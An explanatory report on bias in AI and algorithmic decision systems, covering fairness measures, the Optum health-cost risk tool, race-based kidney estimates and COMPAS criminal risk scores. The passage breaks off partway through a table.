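# Bias and discrimination by AI systems: the documented cases and what they mean for policy

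## What bias, discrimination and amplification mean and how they are measured

Bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic error or skew in a system's output that favours some groups or viewpoints over others. Employers, hospitals, courts, police forces and welfare offices use AI systems to sort people, and more than a billion people a week use chatbots, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Bias in these systems can therefore affect who gets a job interview, medical treatment or a visit from an investigator.

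The International AI Safety Report (2025), a review of the science by 96 experts with an advisory panel from 30 countries, concluded that general-purpose AI can amplify social and political biases and cause concrete harm. The harms it lists are unequal allocation of resources, reinforced stereotypes and the neglect of some groups or viewpoints. Most research has focused on race and gender. At one prominent fairness conference in 2023, papers were twice as likely to address them as to address age. Disability has been studied even less, and the report calls the evidence on people with several marginalised identities inconclusive. In some tests of CV screening, AI models favoured White women's names over Black women's, while in others Black or Hispanic men fared worst.

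The International AI Safety Report (2026) narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and so left out bias. It referred readers to the UN panel for the wider questions, but the panel's passage on discrimination is short.

The 2025 experts defined discrimination as the unfair treatment of people because of attributes such as race, gender, age or religion. Bias and discrimination often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A photo-captioning program that keeps calling male cooks women is biased, even though it is hard to identify anyone it has treated unfairly. A manager who tells a program to skip every applicant over 50 discriminates, even though the program makes no error. Whether a bias is unlawful depends on the law that applies. Most legal systems forbid unequal treatment based on protected characteristics, such as race, sex, age, religion or disability.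 Some also recognise disparate impact, which means that a rule that looks neutral can be unlawful because it disadvantages one group more than others. A chatbot's political slant, for example, is a bias but may not break any discrimination law.

Calling an output skewed also requires some idea of what it should have been. If a disease is more common in one population, a model that predicts it more often there is working correctly. The 2025 International AI Safety Report says that nobody has a general method for distinguishing such differences from data that perpetuate past injustice.

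Errors are easier to count in a narrow system, which developers build to make one kind of decision about one population, than in a general-purpose model, which people can use for almost anything. Researchers have documented racial bias in narrow systems for face recognition, for predicting reoffending and for estimating how much health care a patient needs. A language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce and judge text, may be used both to rank CVs and to answer medical questions. Testers have to choose which uses to try, and finding no bias in one use is little evidence that there is none in another. Image generators are also general-purpose. Studies have found that they draw pilots as men and hairdressers as women, and show too many white people in nearly every occupation, with pastors and rappers among the exceptions.

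### How bias gets in

Modern AI systems learn from examples, which developers call training data, and much of their bias comes from those examples. The data may contain too little about some people. Tigrinya has seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, but translation software has little Tigrinya text to learn from. The United Nations panel cites machine translations from Tigrinya that turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. Within a single country or city, too, a system that generalises from everyone else tends to make more errors about a small subgroup, as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (2020) warned British local authorities in *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*.

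A system can also learn bias from plentiful data. Developers must label each example with the answer the system should learn to predict, and the easiest label to get is often a past human decision. If the label is "this company hired this person" and the company preferred men, the most accurate system will favor men too. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation thought this encoding of existing human bias was perhaps the largest single cause of biased algorithmic decisions.

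When developers cannot observe what matters, they substitute a proxy, which is something they can measure. Academic potential, for example, cannot be measured directly, so developers use grades and test scores, which make pupils from bad schools look as if they had less potential. "Proxy" also means information that reveals a protected characteristic. Removing race from the data does little if home address and shopping habits reveal it. For that reason, Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls removing the characteristic, or "fairness through unawareness", a naive approach.

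Design choices, even well-meant ones, can introduce a skew that was not in the data. For example, Google's Gemini depicted nineteenth-century US senators as women of colour and German soldiers in the Second World War as ethnically diverse. This probably happened because its designers tried to make generated images more diverse but did not foresee requests for historical scenes.

A system can also work well where its developers built it and fail elsewhere. The 2025 International AI Safety Report gives the example of a model for expectant mothers in rural Malawi that was trained on data from mothers in urban Canada.

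### How a system can make bias larger

Amplification is an increase in bias that the AI system itself causes, compared either with its training data or with the decisions people would have made without it. Most people care more about the second comparison, but it is much harder to make because few organisations measured their own bias before they bought the software. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found many cases in which algorithms had preserved or amplified old biases, but judged the evidence "far less clear" on whether algorithms are more biased than the human processes they replace. A biased system may even be an improvement on the process it replaced, so showing that it has made matters worse requires a baseline.

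Training data provide one, and the classic measurement uses photographs of people cooking. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied a program that looked at a picture and named both the activity and the person doing it. For each activity $o$ and gender $g$ they computed a bias score

$$b(o,g)=\frac{c(o,g)}{\sum_{g'} c(o,g')}$$

where $c(o,g)$ is the number of images that pair the two. With two genders, 0.5 is an even split. In the training images a man was the cook 33% of the time. In the program's own output the figure was 16%, so the women's share had risen from about two-thirds to 84%.

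To see why, suppose a program is scored only on correct answers and cannot tell whether the person at the stove is a man or a woman. If two-thirds of the cooks in the data are women, its best guess is always "woman", so it labels every cook a woman. A real program can usually tell, so the share of cooks it labels as women falls somewhere between two-thirds and 100%.

Cooking was an extreme case. For every activity that leaned towards one gender in the training data, Zhao and colleagues subtracted its score in the training data from its score in the output. The mean rise across 212 activities was 5.0 percentage points, or 7.2 for activities that already leaned at least 70% one way. Fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification. In a second task, naming the objects in a picture, the mean rise was 3.6 points.

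"Men Also Like Shopping" also tested a correction that kept the gender ratio for each activity in the program's overall output close to the ratio in the training data. It cut average amplification by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. But the share of cooks the program labeled as men rose only from 16% to 20%, and the target was the training data's own unbalanced 33%. These figures are too old to give a rate for current models, but rewarding a system only for accuracy still favors guessing the majority answer.

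Amplification can also build up over time through a feedback loop, in which a system's output shapes the data or the people that later shape its output. For example, a video service that shows one kind of clip slightly more often will collect more clicks on it, partly for that reason. If the next version learns from those clicks, it will show that kind of clip even more often. The initial difference can be trivial or accidental.

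Reuse of one system by many organisations works differently, because no single decision has to become more biased. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten employers each wrongly reject one in five qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will reject the same qualified applicant about once in ten million. If they all use the same software and it makes the same mistakes for each of them, all ten will reject one in five qualified applicants. Each employer's error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of any one employer would not reveal the difference. The United Nations panel expects strong pressure towards this kind of concentration in general-purpose models, because only a handful of organisations can afford to train the most powerful ones. For hiring, there is real data from software that 156 employers shared.

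Finally, outcomes also depend on how people use a system's advice. The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines automation bias as the tendency to trust AI outputs without sufficient scrutiny. A caseworker who would have treated two families alike may treat them differently once the system flags one of them. The United Nations panel notes that adding a human reviewer, even at every step, "does not automatically improve outcomes", although organisations often present one as the safeguard against a biased system. The panel therefore wants evaluators to test the deployed system together with its users.

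### The measures

Three ratios do most of the work in this field. All the examples below are invented.

The impact ratio compares how often a system selects people from different groups:

$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women pass a screening test, the women's impact ratio is 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US hiring, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. It counts as adverse impact if the women's pass rate is also significantly lower, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a hundred, so this example would probably count as adverse impact.

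The second condition matters because a fixed cut-off can mislead when groups are very small or very large. If five of ten men and three of ten women get through, the ratio is 0.60, and one more successful woman would raise it to 0.80. With 10,000 of each and rates of 50% and 42%, the ratio passes at 0.84, although 800 fewer women got through and chance is not a plausible explanation. Ferrara argues that auditors should replace the single ratio with a statistical test suited to the size of the group, and say so when a group is too small for any conclusion.

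An impact ratio ignores whether the decisions were right. The other two measures count errors, and for that somebody has to know the truth about each case. The false positive rate is the share of people without a condition whom the system wrongly flags:

$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{\text{people wrongly flagged}}{\text{all people without the condition}}$$

Suppose a fraud detector flags 100 of 1,000 honest families in group A and 40 of 1,000 in group B. Its false positive rates are 10% and 4%, so an honest family in group A is two and a half times as likely to be flagged. People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flagged families who are honest, which can be much higher. If group A also contains 20 families committing fraud and the detector catches them all, 100 of the 120 families it flags in that group, or 83%, are honest.

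The miss rate covers the opposite error:

$$\text{miss rate}=\frac{\text{real cases the system fails to detect}}{\text{all real cases}}$$

A camera system that fails to detect 20 of 200 adults and 50 of 200 children has miss rates of 10% and 25%. Its overall miss rate of 17.5% matches neither group's rate, and such an average can hide a good deal of discrimination. A system that looks fair on one measure can look unfair on another, a conflict that became famous through risk scores in American criminal courts.

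### What each kind of evidence can prove

A paired test changes one signal of identity and holds everything else fixed. For example, a researcher submits the same CV to an AI system many times, half the time under a name more common among Black Americans and half under one more common among white Americans. If the scores differ consistently, the name caused the difference, because the CVs are otherwise identical. The system may still be responding to something the name suggests other than race, such as class or age. The test also doesn't measure how many real applicants lost a job, and there may be no employer that uses the system the way the researcher did.

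Audits of deployed systems use records of real people, so they can show the size of a disparity and who bore it. But they are often incomplete because auditors lack data. Auditors need to know each person's race or sex, and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found British financial firms divided over whether to collect such data. They also need to know which decisions were mistakes, and an employer never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Without knowing the mistakes, auditors are left with the impact ratio, which doesn't show what caused a disparity. As Ferrara points out, a gap between men and women may come from a legitimate requirement, such as education, that they meet at different rates. A system can also penalise a group on one feature and favour it on another, so that overall results are equal even though the system treats the groups differently.

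Unlike researchers, courts and regulators can compel an organisation to hand over documents and answer questions. Their findings establish what the organisation did and whether that broke a particular law. A failed claim is weak evidence that a system was fair, because claimants often cannot see how it reached its decision. The United Nations panel counts this lack of transparency among the obstacles to justice. A settlement usually leaves the facts undecided. Even a clear ruling against an organisation may contain no measurement of bias. For example, a regulator can fine an agency for using forbidden personal data without working out how many more people of one group the software flagged.

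## A health-care programme that used cost to measure need

Many American hospitals offer extra help to patients with complicated illnesses, such as a dedicated nurse and additional primary care appointments. These "high-risk care management" programmes are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who would benefit most. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the most widely used products and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

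Researchers usually have to study commercial software from the outside. Obermeyer and colleagues had this tool's inputs, its scores and the medical records of the people it scored, and they knew what its developers had trained it to predict. They could therefore measure the disparity and trace its cause.

### How the tool chose patients

The tool uses a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, which include age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. Its developers deliberately left out race. It predicts how much the patient's care will cost in the coming year, which determines the risk score. At the hospital in the study, a score in the top 3% automatically put a patient forward for the programme. A score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

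Spending measures the care people received, and people can need care that they don't get. Cost is still an attractive label because it is available in many data sets and needs no cleaning, as Obermeyer told Scientific American in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Sicker people do cost more on average, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The choice was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten leading tools, it judged them on how well they predicted cost.

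Ms Allen, who is white, and Ms Carter, who is Black, are two invented patients who are equally ill. Both are 55 and insured, and both have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and anaemia. Ms Allen lives near the hospital and sees a specialist regularly, and her care cost $12,000 last year. Ms Carter lives two bus rides away and loses pay whenever she sees a doctor, so she skipped several appointments and her care cost $10,200. If, for simplicity, the tool predicts that each patient's care will cost the same as last year, and the programme takes anyone with a prediction above $11,000, Ms Allen gets a place and Ms Carter does not.

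A year later, both women have cost exactly what the tool predicted, so a developer who checked the predictions against the bills would find nothing wrong. The tool could make these predictions because people who spent less last year tend to spend less this year, so it didn't have to use or infer Ms Carter's race.

The $1,800 gap in the example is realistic. Obermeyer and colleagues found that care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, or $1,144 less when the specific illnesses were also the same. The Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but needed more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest poverty, distrust of the health system and doctors' own prejudices as possible causes, but do not work out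 how much each contributes.

### What the records showed

The sample consisted of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26%. The number of diagnoses depends partly on how often people see a doctor, so laboratory results are a useful check. These showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

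Whether the tool looks biased depends on what one compares with its score. Write $R$ for the score, $C$ for the patient's actual cost, $H$ for the number of chronic conditions and $E$ for an average. The study found

$$E[C\mid R,\text{Black}]\approx E[C\mid R,\text{white}]$$

$$E[H\mid R,\text{Black}]>E[H\mid R,\text{white}]$$

The tool's scores corresponded to nearly the same costs for Black and white patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the hospital used the scores to measure illness, and the same score did not correspond to the same level of illness in the two groups.

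The tool selected Black patients at a higher rate than white patients, but still selected too few of them because they were so much sicker to begin with. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those whom the tool selected automatically, which works out at roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. An auditor who looked only at the impact ratio, which compares selection rates, might have concluded that the tool favoured Black patients.

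To estimate how far the programme under-selected Black patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced the healthiest white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. These figures are the share of selected patients who were Black, not the share of Black patients who were selected. The 46.5% is probably higher than a real tool would achieve, because the simulation did not add the sicker white patients who had also missed the threshold.

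### Changing the label

A second experiment gives a better idea of what a real repair could do. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, in the same way and without race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. For each model they looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

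| The model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the Black share. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones. Which matters more depends on the programme's purpose, and a hospital that mainly wants to save money could defend using the label in the first row. But according to the paper, these programmes do not reduce costs overall and work mostly by preventing medical crises, which is a reason to prefer one of the other two labels.

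Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the Black share to 29.2%.

The study did not follow the patients who missed out, so nobody knows how many became sicker or died as a result. It applied other studies' results to the patients' test results, and found that the differences in blood pressure and diabetes imply differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30% respectively. These figures describe how much sicker the Black patients already were, not what a place in the programme would have done for them. The study also did not compare the tool with the way doctors chose patients before they had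 it, so it cannot show whether the tool made bias worse.

A similar bias appeared in national data, although the original study covered patients from only one hospital. After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country and found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers then suggested a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, leaving the inputs and the training process unchanged. With this label, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

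Later work supports this explanation. *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) found the same bias in models trained on a nationally representative survey of medical spending. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a method for spotting bad labels before anyone builds a model. About a thousand patients' records were enough to show that chronic conditions were a fairer label than cost.

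Researchers disagree somewhat about whether the label is the whole problem. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes a later guide by Obermeyer and others, which says that a tool with a biased target "will be biased *regardless* of the input variables you include". The guide adds that including race may even help if the target is right. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the hospital case, compares a simple model with a complex one, and argues that inputs also matter when the label is biased. The two patients above show why. If the tool had used only their diagnoses, it would have given them the same score. Including past spending gave them different scores, which improved the forecast of cost but made the tool a worse guide to need. The consulting firm Milliman reported in 2020 that two of its own models, which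 rely on diagnoses, showed no sign of racial bias by Obermeyer's definition. That fits the argument, although Milliman was testing a product it sells.

### What happened to the tool

The product was Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. Although Optum had confirmed the results, it called the study's conclusions "misleading", as Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. UnitedHealth said that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". That was true, but the researchers had traced the bias to this design. The company's better argument was that hospitals should combine the score with other information, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst who said that Impact Pro was a rules-based system and not AI, likewise asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how one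 hospital used it, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. But a threshold that selects patients automatically leaves little room for the doctor's knowledge, and at this hospital doctors barely changed the result when they did have a say.

On 25 October 2019, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth either to show that the tool did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). In December, two US senators, Cory Booker and Ron Wyden, asked federal agencies and five large insurers what they were doing about biased algorithms, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*. Optum was working with the researchers to fix the tool, according to PBS's *Racially-biased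 medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients*. Neither Optum nor the New York regulators appear to have published an outcome, so the 84% reduction is known only from a test, and it is unclear whether the repaired version was ever used on patients.

Health-care algorithms still commonly predict cost. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, pays private health plans more for members whom it expects to cost more. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, a 2026 study, tested a new model that predicted costs far better than the existing formula. The model put 15.8% of Black members in the lowest tenth of expected cost, up from 10.1% under the existing formula, and 22.9% of Hispanic members, up from 12.2%. These shares closely matched actual spending. When spending is unequal, a more accurate forecast reproduces that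 inequality more closely, and plans paid according to it would presumably receive less for many of these members. *Medicare Study Shows Fair Payments for Diverse Populations Are Possible*, a 2025 article in Managed Healthcare Executive, describes research which found that Medicare could reduce disparities by adjusting its formula, without disrupting the payment system.

California has gone furthest in changing what a tool is designed to detect. Its Department of Health Care Services now calculates a monthly risk level for every member of Medi-Cal, the state's insurance programme for people on low incomes. According to the department's *About RSST*, the algorithm also flags people who are not using services they probably need. Under such a system, Ms Carter's skipped appointments could improve her chances of being flagged. Health plans will have to assess everyone the tool rates as high-risk.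 It is too early for results, because the department promised plans at least six months to prepare after guidance due in July 2026.

### Tools that do use race

Other medical tools take race as an explicit input, and most reform since 2019 has focused on these. The best-known is the equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Until 2021 it inflated the result for Black patients by around 16% to 21%, according to *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026). A transplant specialist told CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, that patients accumulate priority on the transplant waiting list only once their estimate falls below 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would have received an adjusted one of about 21 or 22 and accumulated no priority.

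The organisation that runs the US transplant system banned race-based estimates in July 2022. In January 2023 it required hospitals to restore the waiting time Black patients had lost. By June 2025 more than 21,000 candidates had gained a median of 1.7 years, according to the medical reference service Epocrates. Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplants before and after the policy among 181,314 candidates. As Oza reports, they found 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 Black candidates and no fall in other patients' chances. Khazanchi cautioned that the supply of kidneys was growing at the time, which may explain why other patients' chances did not fall. Still, the study provides evidence of what happened to real patients after a repair, which the Optum case lacks.

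Change elsewhere has been slower. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) counted 42 risk calculators that still used race or ethnicity as of March 2025, and reported that many doctors and hospitals were fighting to keep such adjustments. The trade magazine For The Record cites a study that identified 48 calculators, only seven of which had dropped race. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools.

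Federal law also focuses on a tool's inputs. A rule in the Federal Register (2024) forbids federally funded health providers from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patients. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. A hospital that searched its software for race as an input would not have found Impact Pro's bias. A federal court struck down parts of the wider regulation in October 2025, but IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) mentions only provisions on gender identity, so the part about decision tools appears to stand.

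Even the kidney remedy depends on past access to care. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed up 274 Black patients at one hospital who were eligible for extra waiting time, of whom only 109 received it. Another 104 lacked the old laboratory results needed to prove when their kidneys had failed.

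## Risk scores in American criminal courts

Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and whether they must pay bail first. Many judges consult a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime. Officials also use such scores in sentencing, probation and parole.

The best-known scores come from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now called Equivant. According to the news organisation ProPublica, they draw on 137 questions, some answered by defendants and the rest from criminal records. None asks about race. Northpointe keeps the exact formula secret, but *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such tools, reports that it appears to be close to a weighted sum of the answers. Most courtroom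 tools are similarly simple. The review found only one that used modern machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board.

COMPAS gives each defendant three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of reoffending, violence and failure to appear in court. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Northpointe designed the reoffending score to predict a new offence within two years. Nobody can observe every offence, so researchers count new arrests instead, much as the hospital software used costs as a stand-in for illness.

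### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

In *Machine Bias* and a companion article on its methods, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica argued in May 2016 that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Its reporters had used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, which used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial. They matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of rearrest. The main comparison covered 7,214 people, including these two groups:

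| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate (medium or high score among those with no new arrest) | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate (low score among those with a new arrest) | 28% | 48% |
| Had a new arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

A Black defendant with no new arrest was nearly twice as likely as a white one to have received a medium or high score. When ProPublica counted only high scores as predictions of rearrest, the ratio was three to one. Longer criminal records did not fully explain the difference in scores. Among defendants of the same sex with similar ages, previous crimes and later arrests, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score.

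Northpointe replied that ProPublica had applied the wrong test. The last row of the table shows that a medium or high score was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked the whole scale and found that equal scores corresponded to roughly equal rates of rearrest in both groups. A judge could therefore read a 7 the same way for a Black defendant and a white one.

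A high score indicated a lower risk of rearrest for women than for men. Among defendants with high scores, 47.5% of women had a new arrest within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe offered a separate version of the tool for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Barenstein (2019) showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that ProPublica also made a mistake with its data. The reporters removed people with less than two years of follow-up who had no new arrest but kept those who did. This inflated the share of defendants with a new arrest. It did not affect the false positive rates, which depend only on people with no new arrest, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

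### Why a score cannot pass both tests

The conflict between ProPublica's test and Northpointe's would have arisen with almost any score. In a hypothetical example, groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants. In group A 500 will be rearrested, and in group B 400 will, so the base rates are 50% and 40%. A score labels each defendant high or low risk. The score is calibrated, meaning that each label implies the same chance of rearrest in both groups, here 70% for high risk and 30% for low risk.

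| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, new arrest | 350 | 175 |
| High risk, no new arrest | 150 | 75 |
| Low risk, new arrest | 150 | 225 |
| Low risk, no new arrest | 350 | 525 |
| False positive rate | 150 / 500 = 30% | 75 / 600 = 12.5% |
| Miss rate | 150 / 500 = 30% | 225 / 400 = 56% |

Group A has a higher base rate, so a calibrated score has to put more of its members in the high-risk category. Three in ten of those people will have no new arrest, so group A also has more false positives, drawn from a smaller pool of people with no new arrest.

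Suppose a court tries to fix this by relabelling 300 of group A's high-risk defendants, chosen at random, as low risk. Group A's false positive rate falls to 12%, almost the same as group B's. But "low risk" now means a 45% chance of rearrest in group A and a 30% chance in group B. A judge who knew this would have a reason to treat two people with the same label differently because of their group. Group A's miss rate has also risen to 72%, so the groups' error rates still differ.

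Chouldechova showed why with one equation. Write $p$ for the base rate and $\text{PPV}$ (positive predictive value) for the share of high-risk people who have a new arrest. Then

$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{miss rate})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same miss rate, only the first fraction can differ. It equals 1 for group A, which has a base rate of 50%, and 0.67 for group B, which has a base rate of 40%, so group A's false positive rate must be 1.5 times group B's.

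Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a more general version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They showed that a calibrated score can give both groups the same average score among people who would reoffend, and the same average among people who would not, only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Even coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem covers any way of estimating risk, so judges who rely on their own estimates face the same conflict.

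Which test matters more depends on what a high score leads to. If it leads to punishment, false positives harm defendants. Under a hypothetical rule that adds 30 days in jail for a medium or high score, Black defendants with no new arrest would serve about six more days, on average, than white defendants with no new arrest, given Broward's false positive rates. If a high score leads to help, such as drug treatment, a false positive may benefit the defendant.

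Better prediction would reduce the conflict, because a PPV close to 100% makes both false positive rates small. Current tools are far from that. ProPublica found that COMPAS ranked a pair of defendants correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. A systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found that six pretrial tools scored between 64% and 73% on a similar measure.

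### The case against relying on judges alone

Even a mediocre score may be an improvement if judges do worse without it. The strongest evidence comes from bail decisions in New York City, which Jon Kleinberg and a different group of co-authors analysed in 2018. Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, but the courts had assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore use what happened to people released by lenient judges to estimate what similar people jailed by strict judges would have done.

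Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount that the judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Strict judges jailed extra defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, rather than just the next riskiest. Judges also seemed to give the current charge too much weight. They tended to release high-risk people who faced minor charges and to jail low-risk people who faced serious ones.

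In simulations, following the researchers' model could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly meant failing to appear in court. The model could also reduce racial disparities while achieving these gains. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites research in which some judges set systematically harsher bail conditions than others in cases that looked alike on paper.

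These results support a model that the researchers built, not the simpler tools that courts have bought. Another study in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review compared judges with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial tool. The PSA made more errors than the judges and had a higher false positive rate, so following it would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often.

### What an arrest record measures

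An arrest depends on what the police do as well as what the defendant does. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites survey data in which Black people make up about 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. Black and white Americans are about equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but police arrest Black people for possession at roughly twice the rate.

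Using arrests to measure reoffending weakens Northpointe's defence. Suppose that 50 of every 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods will commit a drug offence, and that the police will catch 30 of them in one neighbourhood and 15 in the other. A score perfectly calibrated to arrests would put the risk at 30% in the first and 15% in the second, although the residents are equally likely to offend. ProPublica's error rates have the same weakness, because some of the people it counted as false positives may have committed crimes without getting caught. Arrest data can also influence where police patrol, which produces further arrests.

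The distortion probably varies by crime, and the evidence for it is strongest for drug offences. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that arrests for violent crime are racially skewed too, but acknowledge that there are reliable data only on who gets arrested, not on who commits crimes. Missed court dates are a more trustworthy outcome because courts record them without relying on police patrols. The objection is therefore weaker against the New York study than against COMPAS.

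In the hospital case, researchers could check the software against blood tests and replace cost with a better label. Courts have no equivalent record of undetected crime. They can predict missed court dates instead, or leave out the most skewed arrests, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai suggest for drug offences, but neither approach measures offending.

### Does fairness make scores less accurate?

Many researchers argue that making a model fairer usually makes it less accurate. The most accurate model uses the available information without restriction, and forcing it to equalise selection rates or error rates limits how it can use that information. In a criminal court, this could mean releasing more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think this trade-off is overstated, and also that COMPAS makes social bias worse.

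They tested the second claim by training a standard statistical model to predict the COMPAS scores in ProPublica's data, rather than arrests. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high-risk score in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. This shows that an imitation of COMPAS can exaggerate the racial gap in COMPAS scores, much as the photo-labelling program exaggerated the share of women among cooks, but not that COMPAS itself amplifies bias. The scores are those the finished product gave to defendants in Broward County, although the paper calls them COMPAS's training data. Finding out whether COMPAS increased bias would require the data that Northpointe trained it on, or the decisions judges would have made without it.

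The paper also reports that being Black raises a person's score by 12% to 19% when everything else is equal, including criminal history. However, its variables don't include previous arrests, which strongly affect COMPAS scores, so longer arrest records may explain part of the difference. ProPublica's 45% figure is better evidence of a racial gap because it adjusts for previous crimes.

The argument about accuracy is sound in principle. If arrest records exaggerate how often Black defendants reoffend, a model corrected for this may predict crime more accurately even though it predicts arrests less accurately. Whether it does depends on the size of the correction, and the paper acknowledges that a correction could go too far.

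The paper's first experiment went much too far. It required a model to rate similar shares of Black and non-Black people as high risk, then checked the ratings against new arrests. The model rated 14 of 621 Black people and 9 of 623 others as high risk. It flagged only 20 of the 441 people who had a new arrest, while the unrestricted model flagged 210. Racial bias in arrests cannot justify missing so many, because the model also missed 171 of the 179 non-Black people with a new arrest. The problem is easy to overlook because the paper uses "positive" to mean high risk in one passage and low risk in another.

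A second experiment, which aimed for equal error rates, supports the authors better. The paper's counts show the following errors among the same 1,244 people:

| | Unrestricted model | Model aiming for equal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Black people wrongly flagged | 96 of 359 (27%) | 27 of 359 (8%) |
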